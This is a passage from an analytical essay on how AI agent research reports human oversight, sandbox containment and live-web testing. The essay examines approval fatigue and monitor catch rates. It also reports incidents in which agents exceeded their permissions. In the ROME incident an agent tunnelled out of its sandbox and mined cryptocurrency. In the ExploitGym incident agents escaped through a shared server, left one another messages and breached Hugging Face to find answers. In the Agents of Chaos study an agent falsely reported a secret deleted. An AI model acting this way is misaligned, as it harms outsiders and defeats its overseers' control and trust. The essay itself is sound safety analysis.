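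The better-supported complaint is that few researchers study the people who supervise agents. Wang and colleagues found little attention to the limits of the people who do the configuring and approving. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise describes the literature as mostly conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little about how people oversee AI systems at work. Yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

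The review used only public documentation for the 21 systems, and one researcher coded most of the material, with spot checks from another. It is also already out of date in one respect. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Four months after their cut-off, a model began reviewing actions by default in new sessions on several Claude Code plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A person takes over only when the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent asks.

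### From "humans observed the runs" to "harm was prevented"

Microsoft's paper on Magentic-One, among others, mentions human observers. It is natural to read such a sentence as saying that the observers kept the experiment safe, but that conclusion needs several premises:

- The observer saw the harmful action before it took effect.
- The observer understood what it would do.
- The observer was paying attention at that moment.
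- The observer could stop it, and did.

The conclusion fails if any one of the premises fails. If each premise holds 90% of the time when the ones above it hold (an invented figure), an observer who is good at every part of the job still stops only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of harmful actions.

A further assumption is that the agent attempted something harmful. If nobody pressed the stop button in 400 runs, the agent may have behaved well throughout, or the observer may have missed something. Finding out which requires reviewing the traces afterward.

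#### The reviewer who reads only the summary

Someone who only reads the agent's final report after each run is too late to stop any of its actions. Reading the report closely does not help much either, because the agent selects what goes in it, and the agents that Jha and colleagues tested left out about half of their risky behaviours. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that seeing only the final result made it hard to understand what the agent had done.

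A summary can still support a real checkpoint if the agent writes it before the last irreversible step, such as submitting an order. The reviewer then has the time and authority to intervene, but still judges the agent on its own account of its work. Anthropic withheld this kind of evidence from its monitor. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds the same weakness in automated research agents, where a person who receives only the output cannot observe the internal failures most likely to matter.

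Access to the full record helps only people who know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed silent defects because they ran generic tests rather than tests designed to expose a fault.

#### The reviewer who approves hundreds of prompts

A person who must approve every action has the chance to stop each one before it happens, but may not pay attention to the request or understand it. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys.

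Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

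Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which took participants through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually let 40.3% of these seven through and refused the rest. The sessions were short and gave people frequent reasons to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command among many harmless ones. Long agent runs probably resemble Anthropic's setting more closely. There is no single human catch rate that readers can apply to a paper that doesn't report its own.

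Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks because most prompts concern harmless commands that users should approve. The comparison with whole plans, 39% of which users reject, is more suggestive. Users may reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, but they are evidently reading them.

Users can approve an agent's action without understanding what it will do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned prompts off or approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked the information they needed to decide, and a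 few reports involved both problems. People don't report every accident, so these counts show how approval fails but not how often.

The claim that a human approved every action becomes weaker as the number of actions grows. It means a good deal for a run with four consequential steps but very little for one with 300.

### Does a capability paper owe an account of this?

Authors can fairly object that much of this is outside their contribution. A team that has found a better way for agents to plan web searches has contributed a planning method, and whoever turns it into a product is responsible for approval screens, refunds and complaint routes. Shi and DiFranzo accept part of this. They acknowledge that some of the 46 papers they examined had other aims, that complaint routes may be in a company's terms of service, and that a read-only query has little need for rollback. One of their examples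 is ReAct, an influential 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The ReAct paper shows its traces but leaves authority, recovery and contestability outside its contribution.

The objection seems right about future products. But in an experiment on copied websites with invented passengers, resetting the container is enough to recover from any error, and there are no real passengers to complain. The zero for contestability among research papers is therefore poor evidence of neglect.

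A focus on capability is a weak reason for a paper to omit how its own experiments were supervised. If the agent could reach real people or websites, outsiders bore some of the risk, whatever the paper was about. Supervision can also change the result. When an observer corrects the agent, or stops a bad run and restarts it, the success rate reflects the observer's work as well as the agent's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points, so a table of capability scores would show them as practically equal. To reach the same reliability of 76%, however, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

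Researchers who write that humans oversaw their runs presumably want to reassure readers. It takes about two sentences to say who watched, what they saw and how often they stepped in. If the researchers don't have that information, they should drop the claim.

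## What a claim of containment asserts

Containment, unlike supervision, is supposed to limit what an agent can reach or change even when nobody is watching. For example, an agent in a container with no network connection can't email a customer list to a stranger, even if it tries to follow a planted instruction to do so.

A claim of containment is about the software and hardware around the model. It is easy to confuse with the claim that the model behaved well or the claim that the environment was only a simulation.

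### Good behaviour and simulated targets

Containment limits what an AI can do to the outside world even if the AI misbehaves, so a model that refuses to misbehave is not thereby contained. *Containment Verification* (2026) sorts safety methods by where they act. Safety training acts on the AI itself and can offer at most statistical assurance about situations like those in training. Other methods act on a layer between the AI and the outside world, where a guarantee can cover anything the AI might output. To prove such a guarantee, the paper represents the AI as a procedure with an empty body, so the proof cannot rely on the AI's good behaviour. The proof covers only the layer it describes, so a flaw in the underlying operating system could still defeat the guarantee.

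If a paper reports that its agent never tried to leave the sandbox, that is a finding about the agent's behavior. The sandbox may not have been able to stop an attempt.

In a simulated environment such as a text adventure, an agent that "deletes the server" only changes a variable in the game, because the program accepts a fixed list of moves and can't affect anything outside the game. But many simulated environments run on real computers that may have a network connection.

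In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found that its prompts had made a false claim of containment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines had live access after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, and nobody had checked. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, mostly on the assumption that they were part of the exercise. In four of those runs, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website.

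*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that AI researchers use "sandbox" for simulators and supervised trials, as well as for the restricted environments that security engineers call sandboxes. These have different boundaries. A simulator is limited by its model of the world, while a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks, is limited by its network controls.

Agents can also harm outsiders without escaping their sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in virtual machines that were isolated from its other systems but deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code,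 which the volunteer refused. AISI stresses that no agent escaped the sandbox, so a report on this evaluation could have truthfully stated that all experiments ran in a sandbox.

### The parts of a specific claim

AISI, in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, separates isolation into three axes: which tools the agent may use, how well the host machine is protected, and what the agent can reach over the network. The incidents of the past year suggest that a paper has to be more specific than that, and cover at least these points:

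- *Isolation of the process.* What separates the agent's programs from the host machine and from other runs? Containers share the host's operating system kernel, whereas each virtual machine has its own. AISI offers containers for getting started and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.
- *Outbound network access.* Which addresses can the agent reach, and what enforces the limit? A line in the prompt enforces nothing.
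- *Credentials.* A paper should list the logins and keys inside the sandbox and what each one permits. It also matters whether several runs share the same login, because then a log may not show which agent used it.
- *Shared services.* Sandboxed agents often need a package server, which supplies software to install, or a cache of web pages. Such a service may have more access than the agent does, and other agents may be using it at the same time.
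- *Resource limits.* An agent can waste processor time, storage and money without reaching anything outside.
- *Alerts.* What would count as a breach, who would hear about it, and could that person stop the run? AISI's alert came from its general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July.

Blocking traffic also does not hide information that is already inside the agent's environment. In a separate test, AISI cut off an agent's external network access, apart from internal connections to language models, and asked it to explore its surroundings. The agent worked out the full name of the person running it, the name of the organisation and the layout of part of AISI's cloud infrastructure.

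Singh and colleagues propose combining such evidence by a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. For containment, this means that excellent isolation of the host cannot make up for missing information about the network. An average across the six points would hide that gap, since a paper could score well on the other five even if its agent had access to the whole internet.

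### ROME: a disclosure in a section on training data

*Let It Flow*, a capability paper released in December 2025 by a team affiliated with Alibaba, presents ROME, an open-source agent model, and the software used to train it. It reports results such as 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In a safety data subsection of the part on training data, the team discloses that its agent had acted "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" during training.

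The first sign was an early-morning alert from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which had flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the model starting the relevant steps.

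The team reports two especially serious behaviours. The agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, and it diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of the assigned tasks or needed to complete them. The team attributes both to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outcomes.

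In response, the team analysed its logs, sorted the problems into three categories (safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness) and assembled training data on them. It also built a system that plants opportunities for unsafe behaviour in ordinary tasks. These steps are all meant to change how the model behaves. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers had also tightened restrictions on the model, but the paper's account of the incident does not specify any change to the sandbox.

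That omission is awkward because an earlier section of the paper says the sandbox software restricts network access with a separate policy for each sandbox. The paper does not reconcile the two passages. Perhaps the policies were switched off for these runs, or allowed too much, or the agent got around them. Someone who wants to use the software, one of the paper's main contributions, would need to know which of these happened.

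The account also leaves out how many runs were affected, out of how many, how long the incident lasted, who controlled the outside address and whether anyone outside Alibaba was affected. The attribution to the agent seems fairly well supported, since the coincidence recurred and the model's logs also supported it, but readers can't check the match without the logs. On the five-step scale, the story of the detection is *specified*, and the claim about the network policies is barely more than *mentioned*.

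### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents carried out a smaller part.

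In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing software packages through an internal server. This claim is better than most of those quoted earlier because it specifies the one permitted path. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives enough detail to compare the intended isolation with what happened.

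| What OpenAI intended | What proved false |
|---|---|
| Agents could install packages but had no direct route to the internet | The package server could reach the internet, and from 26 May agents used it as a way out |
| Agents on separate tasks worked alone | From mid-May, agents left one another messages on the same server |
| A login shared by many runs gave access to software packages | By 26 June, agents had used it to gain administrator control of the server |

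All three failures involved one shared service. Each agent had its own container, but all the agents used the same login for the service, which had a better network connection than the containers did. Agents could leave messages without exploiting a security flaw, because the shared login allowed them to write files.

OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that normally discourage or block attacks, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. This is a defensible way to run such a test, but it meant that containment could not rely on the models' refusals. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in this evaluation.

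OpenAI's alerts worked better than its response to them. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After agents overloaded the package server on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day. They compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

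OpenAI had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate about its own monitor in hindsight, and its staff had already received one alert in June and let the run continue. OpenAI has since set a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also begun building more isolated sandboxes and now requires the monitoring for tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

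### Tying the claim to a configuration

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, proposes that researchers stop making general claims of containment and instead give an argument specific to each evaluation's configuration. The argument should state the agent's tools and privileges, the network paths out, the threat model (what the agent might try and what it is able to do), and "a measured or justified bound on escape".

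Writing down the argument for containment exposes its assumptions. For the ExploitGym runs, the argument might have been roughly that agents can reach a package server, the server can reach the internet, and many runs share a login to the server, but the agents will not find a new flaw in it. The last assumption looks weak because the evaluation was designed to measure how well agents find and exploit flaws. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got through using previously unknown flaws.

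A *measured* bound comes from letting agents try to escape and counting how often they do. As with any clean test record, zero escapes in n attempts leaves room for a rate of about 3/n, so 3,000 failed attempts would support a bound of 0.1% per run. That sounds reassuring until one allows for the number of runs. If each run independently has probability p of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in N runs is

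1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 0.1% and N at 1,000, this comes to 63%.

The independence assumption also fails when agents can share what they learn. In the OpenAI incident, one agent's discovery became available to every agent that read the messages, so a rate measured on agents working alone would have been far too low. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. A team that measured escapes only on solvable tasks would have missed most of the pressure to cheat. Because the bound depends on what the agent can do, it no longer applies when a more capable model runs in the same sandbox.

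A *justified* bound rests on an argument from the system's design. The simplest argument is that the machine has no network connection. A formal proof like the one in *Containment Verification* is more elaborate, and it is only as reliable as its description of the system. The simple argument would be enough for many capability papers. A team testing a shopping agent on copied websites can say in two sentences that the container had no route to an outside network and that someone checked by trying to connect.

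Some published figures are neither measured nor justified. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) models an incident as five events that must all occur: the agent cheats on its task, escapes containment, finds usable access, persists, and goes undetected. The risk is the product of five conditional probabilities, which the paper fixes in advance and uses in a simulation. This structure is useful because it shows that an escape alone need not become an incident. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. The risk would be about 3% if every probability were 0.5, and about 33% if every one were 0.8. Running the simulation more times would not show which inputs are more accurate.

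Siddik's proposal is an item on a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that evaluations following it have fewer escapes. One person selected and classified the review's sources, and the review relies on the companies' preliminary accounts from July. OpenAI's August report has since supplied much of the missing detail. It also strengthens the case for listing shared services explicitly, which Siddik's short formula does not do.

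### Whether candour costs authors

The ROME team volunteered an embarrassing finding and got a headline about an agent that "freed itself". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also lists the incident in a public monitor as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). A team that saw the same firewall alerts but left them out of its paper would have neither the headline nor the entry. OpenAI published a long technical report, but the headline on Forlini's (2026) account, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still drew attention to what the company had not disclosed.

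Companies can often realistically stay silent when their models break into other organisations' systems. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it reached had not noticed. A draft industry scheme for reporting such incidents offers no formal legal protection to companies that come forward, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

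Still, only a handful of examples suggest that disclosure carries a penalty, and it has benefits too. The ROME team used the incident to motivate its safety data, and a story about an unexpectedly resourceful agent also advertises the agent's capability. In its first statement, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Disclosure can also prompt other organisations to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic began its search two days after that statement and found incidents dating back to April that it had not known about.

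The larger problem is that readers may take a lack of reported escapes as evidence of containment. If two teams each run 1,000 trials with an escape rate of 1%, a team that examines its network logs might report ten escapes, while a team that keeps no logs could honestly report none and look safer. The ROME team learned of its problem from a cloud provider's firewall, which a university group with a few machines of its own may not have.

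A team that searches for incidents may still miss some. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in those transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

Reporting the total number of runs would make the comparison fairer. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas the ROME account describes an alarming incident but gives no rate. AISI's ten runs in 122 is a much higher rate, but the two figures come from different tasks, and AISI had left the internet open on purpose. Papers with no incidents to report could also state how many runs' network logs the team checked, what it looked for, and that it found no unexpected connection. The network audit by Jha and colleagues came close to this.

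## Testing agents on the live web

In a live-web test, researchers deliberately relax containment by letting the agent act on websites that other people run. Those people usually don't know about the experiment. Researchers accept this because real sites change, break and react in ways that copies don't. Papers often describe live-web tests as "real-world" evaluation, but they also use that phrase for tests that run entirely on the researchers' own servers.

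### Five settings called "real-world"

| Setting | Example | Gain in realism | Cost in safety and repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated site | WebShop, a simulated shop | The agent has to search and choose for itself | Very little; anyone can reset and rerun it |
| Self-hosted copy | The shop and forum in WebArena | Working software with logins and stored data | Damage stays on the researchers' server if the network is closed |
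| Live site, reading only | Looking up a price on Amazon | Current content, pop-ups, advertisements and bot checks | The agent uses somebody else's server, and the right answer changes |
| Live site, changing something | Booking a test drive | Real consequences | Outsiders bear some of the harm, and the next run starts from a changed site |
| Live site with a real account or money | An email account or a stored card | The whole task, including other people's reactions | The agent can leak, delete or spend, and no two runs start from the same history |

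The table excludes the original version of Mind2Web, a widely used set of web tasks from 2023, because it scores agents on saved pages. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that an agent on these pages can only follow the path that a person recorded. Copies of websites let the agent explore, but they cover few sites because modern websites are very hard to replicate in full.

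The line between reading a live site and changing it is less clear than it looks in the table. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labeled 4,939 actions on 193 live websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Typing a review without submitting it is safe. Adding an item to a cart is low-risk, because the user can reverse it and it affects nobody else. Posting the review, booking a test drive or sending an email is high-risk. These levels are defined mostly from the user's point of view, though. If a ticket site reserves a seat as soon as it is added to the cart, a user who abandons the cart has still briefly kept another customer from buying that seat.

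Frontier models of the time labelled fewer than 60% of the actions correctly and caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. After training on the dataset, a small model caught 76% of high-risk actions, up from 20%, but still missed about one in four. Telling an agent to "only read" is therefore a weak way to keep a test in the third setting, and a harness that blocks form submissions is a better one. Even the annotators sometimes couldn't tell what a button would do without pressing it. Their instructions allowed them to press it when that happened, so building the dataset probably changed a few things on real sites.

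### Repeating a live test

Live tasks go out of date quickly. When Xue and colleagues sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks about two years after their release, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) could give stable answers for only 22.3% of the live tasks in *WebVoyager*, because the rest were open-ended or depended on changing information such as flight prices. *WebCanvas* (2024) found that the location of the agent's IP address affected results, and that models which did well on saved pages did not necessarily do well on live ones.

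Xue and colleagues built a replacement called Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and promised to replace tasks that stop working. Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark usable, but papers published a year apart may report scores on different sets of tasks.

Other teams also send agents to the same sites. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 further evaluations on Online-Mind2Web. If each covered all 300 tasks, that makes 6,600 attempts, or about 49 per website. A large retailer would not notice them, but these later runs may not have had whatever supervision the original runs had.

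### Magentic-One's account of its own risks

Microsoft's *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the harness of the same name, which later set off the campus security incident. The paper includes an unusually candid section on risks. The models involved, GPT-4o and o1-preview, are long out of date, so their behaviour is only of historical interest, but the disclosure is still worth reading closely.

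The team used three benchmarks. WebArena runs on self-hosted copies of websites, while GAIA and AssistantBench require agents to find answers on public websites. The stated safeguards were containers, synthetic sites where possible, models with safety training and filters, and "closely monitoring logs during and after execution". The agents still attempted several actions that the team considered risky.

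| What the agents did | Where | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Kept trying to log in after a configuration error until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password | A WebArena copy | Not stated separately |
| Noticed that a copied forum was not Reddit and set off for the real one | From a copy towards the live web | A network block |
| Accepted cookie notices and website terms with no person involved | Not stated | Apparently nothing |
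| Tried to enlist people by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and drafting a freedom of information request | Not stated | Missing tools or accounts, human observers, or both |

The suspended account belonged to a copy of a website, so no outside company locked anyone out. On a live site, the same error could have locked a real account and sent its owner a password reset message. The agents refused to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. They did not stop at terms and conditions, so they may have agreed to some that nobody on the team had read.

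The attempts to enlist outsiders worried the team most. Fourney and colleagues write that these failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts "and/or were stopped by human observers". The "and/or" leaves it unclear which safeguard worked. If the agents had no email account, for example, containment prevented the harm, and the observers may never have stopped anything. The section omits how many observers there were, what they were told to look for, and how often they intervened.

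The paper also gives no counts beyond "a handful of cases", but its other numbers allow a rough guess at the rate. The team ran two versions of the system on the test sets of GAIA (300 questions) and AssistantBench (181 questions), for a total of 962 runs. If a handful means five and all five came from these runs, the rate was about 0.5%. But the team also ran development tasks, and it says that the attempts continued until it prompted the agents otherwise, so the rate before that change was probably higher.

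Fourney and colleagues say that a task could take tens of minutes. At an assumed 20 minutes each, the 962 runs would total about 320 hours, and the team's test software can run many tasks at once. People may have watched every run live, but it seems more likely that they watched some and read the logs of others. The phrase "during and after" could describe either kind of monitoring.

On the five-step scale, the network block is *specified* and the human observers are only *mentioned*. Even so, this section is far more informative than a sentence saying that humans oversaw the experiments.

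### How other papers describe their live runs

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SeeAct, an early agent that navigates by looking at screenshots. *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) addressed how to test agents safely. The table compares these two papers with WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench, the 2026 benchmark of live production sites described earlier.

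| Paper | Limits on the live runs | Who or what could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naihin and colleagues, 2023 | 29 tasks, mostly harmless by design | A second model that reads each action first; people review the suspicious ones |
| Zheng and colleagues (SeeAct), 2024 | No tasks that need a login | Researchers watching for orders and profile changes |
| He and colleagues, 2024 | 15 websites, none needing a login or CAPTCHA; 15 steps | The design needs no person; people judged the screenshots afterwards |
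| Xue and colleagues, 2025 | No sites with strong bot protection; 25 or 50 steps for most agents | The main text names nobody |
| ClawBench, 2026 | Live tasks up to the last irreversible request | The harness, which blocks that request |

The SeeAct statement is one sentence long, but it is better than most because it names the harms the observers were there to prevent. It doesn't say how often they stepped in. The runs behind the headline result, 51.1% of live tasks completed, also involved much closer human control than the word "monitor" suggests. A person translated each of the model's written plans into a click or a keystroke, and could have declined to do so. This amounts to human approval before every action, although SeeAct introduced it to measure planning ability rather than for safety.

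Zheng and colleagues say the ban on logins was meant to comply with user agreements. The ban helps, but a site's terms can also restrict automated visits that don't involve logging in.

He et al. say that researchers should respect CAPTCHAs, and they prompt the agent to look for the information elsewhere. But they give "technical limitations" as the reason for leaving CAPTCHA-protected sites out of the benchmark. Xue et al. removed such sites because agents could not finish the tasks. Excluding these sites spares the owners who have most clearly objected to bots. It also means that agents are tested only on sites that admit them, so the success rates probably overstate how well they would do on the web as a whole.

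Naihin and colleagues wanted tests that could run on the open internet every day with little human effort. Their monitor, built on GPT-3.5, scores each proposed action for safety and halts the run if the score is too low. It flagged 98.3% of the bad outputs in the test data, and 82.1% of its flags were correct.

Those figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers started with 1,965 recorded outputs from the AutoGPT agent. They read 100, found none unsafe, and treated the whole set as safe, although finding none in 100 is compatible with a rate of 3%, or about 58 unsafe outputs in the full set. They then wrote 57 unsafe or off-task outputs by hand and used them to replace a random 30% of the originals. That is about 590 replacements, so each handwritten example appears roughly ten times, and the catch rate is based on at most 57 different cases.

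The 30% share also makes the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. The published figures imply that the monitor raised a false alarm on about 9.2% of safe outputs. If only one output in a hundred were bad, the share of correct alarms would be

(0.01 × 0.983) / (0.01 × 0.983 + 0.99 × 0.092) ≈ 10%.

Nine out of ten interruptions would then be false alarms, and people would probably learn to ignore them. Naihin and colleagues present the monitor as a basic first version, and stopping an action just before it reaches the internet is a sound idea. ClawBench's fixed block is simpler, but it works only because annotators have already studied every task.

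### What site owners can see and refuse

None of these safeguards involves getting the site owner's permission. An owner who does not want automated visitors can say so in the terms of service, use CAPTCHAs, or publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and its designers intended it for search engine crawlers rather than agents that fill in forms. An owner can also block any agents they recognise.

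Many agents are hard to recognise. Staufer and colleagues, whose index covers 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025, looked at what the developers document about conduct on the web:

- Seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers, meaning a fixed name that the agent gives to websites and a list of the internet addresses it uses.
- Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.
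- Six say that their crawlers respect robots.txt, which need not cover an agent carrying out a user's task.
- Sixteen have no clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of access.
- One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests.

Request signing addresses a weakness of the other identifiers. The name that a browser sends is only text, which any program can copy. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from that developer's agent. It doesn't show that the agent has permission to be there or that its task is harmless, but it lets the website's owner admit one agent, refuse another and complain to the right company.

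Developers disagree with site owners about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow robots.txt. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's argument has some force when a customer wants the product, but it is much weaker for a benchmark, where the site is serving an experiment and nobody intends to buy anything.

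Research teams could avoid most of this dispute with little effort by giving their agent an honest name and a contact address, following robots.txt, and keeping the number of visits low. Some sites will then block the agent, which lowers its score and makes the test less like ordinary use, especially if the commercial agents they are studying do not identify themselves.

### *Agents of Chaos*

The experiment here that differs most from a fixed benchmark dates from February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, a real email account, unrestricted command-line access and a place on a private Discord chat server. This is the fifth setting in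 the first table, though most of the people the agents met had volunteered.

One researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a fictional password secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some pressure, it asked for confirmation, wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash had lost access to its mail, but the message was still on the provider's server.

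In other failures, agents gave information or control to people who weren't entitled to it. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, then handed over the whole email, including the number. In another attack, someone changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent noticed the trick in the original channel, but in a new private channel it accepted the impostor, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative control.

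The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on planted instructions, and another warned a fellow agent that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering. Shapira and colleagues say they did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that a failure is possible, which takes only one example, so their results can't be used to estimate how often agents would fail or resist.

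The setup also made failures more likely. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, its agents are not meant for several users at once, and untrusted people should not have direct access to them. The researchers deliberately ignored that advice to resemble the way people actually deploy agents, so some of the results reflect careless installation as much as the models. The web version links to raw chat logs, which lets readers check this more fully than usual and puts much of the account at *supported by evidence*.

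### When strangers become part of the experiment

The virtual machines in *Agents of Chaos* were isolated, but the email accounts were not, and the agents affected people and systems outside the group. Ash, one of the agents, posted about the password episode on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Acquaintances outside the laboratory then told the team that another agent on Moltbook had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

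In a later trial, a researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed that a man was planning violence and told Ash to warn everyone. According to *Agents of Chaos*, Ash emailed its full mailing list "and beyond". The accused was called "Haman Harasha", after the villain of the Book of Esther, so the message defamed no real person. Some of the people who received it complained about spam. Only an unrelated temporary suspension kept the accusation off Moltbook.

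Universities normally require an ethics board to review research on people before it starts. It is not obvious whether a live agent test counts as such research. US federal rules define a human subject roughly as a living person whom a researcher gets information about by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A test in which an agent reads prices on a shop's website involves no such person. If an agent emails a textbook author for help and the team then analyses the reply, the author looks very much like a research subject who never agreed to take part. If the email is an accident and nobody studies the reply, the rules may not apply, even though answering it takes the author just as much time.

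The participants in *Agents of Chaos* were volunteers. Its ethics statement discusses the concentration of power over AI but doesn't mention a review board or the consent of outsiders. The team may well have had a review, but a reader would reasonably look for a mention of it because the agents sent unsolicited email.

Self-hosted copies of websites reduce the problem of consent but do not remove it. WebArena's forum contains posts crawled from Reddit. An agent's replies on the copy can't reach the people who wrote the posts, but those people did not agree to take part in an experiment either.

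### Whether only live tests reveal real failures

Naihin and colleagues argue that sandboxes miss much of what makes the real world difficult, and that nobody can release agents safely without first testing them in the real world. Shapira and colleagues add that a benchmark can contain only situations that its designers thought of and knew how to score. The "arrests" list supports this claim because it includes a stranger's agent accusing the agent under test of theft, which a benchmark designer probably would not have included.

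But tests can also reveal real failures without using the live web. While working on copies of websites, Magentic-One's agents got an account suspended and headed for the real Reddit. Jha and colleagues reproduced their meltdowns with simulated errors. Most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* occurred between an agent and a willing researcher on a private chat server, and a test with a local chat program and invented email could probably have produced the same impersonation and leaked Social Security number. The designers needed several people with conflicting aims and enough time to be inventive more than they needed the public internet.

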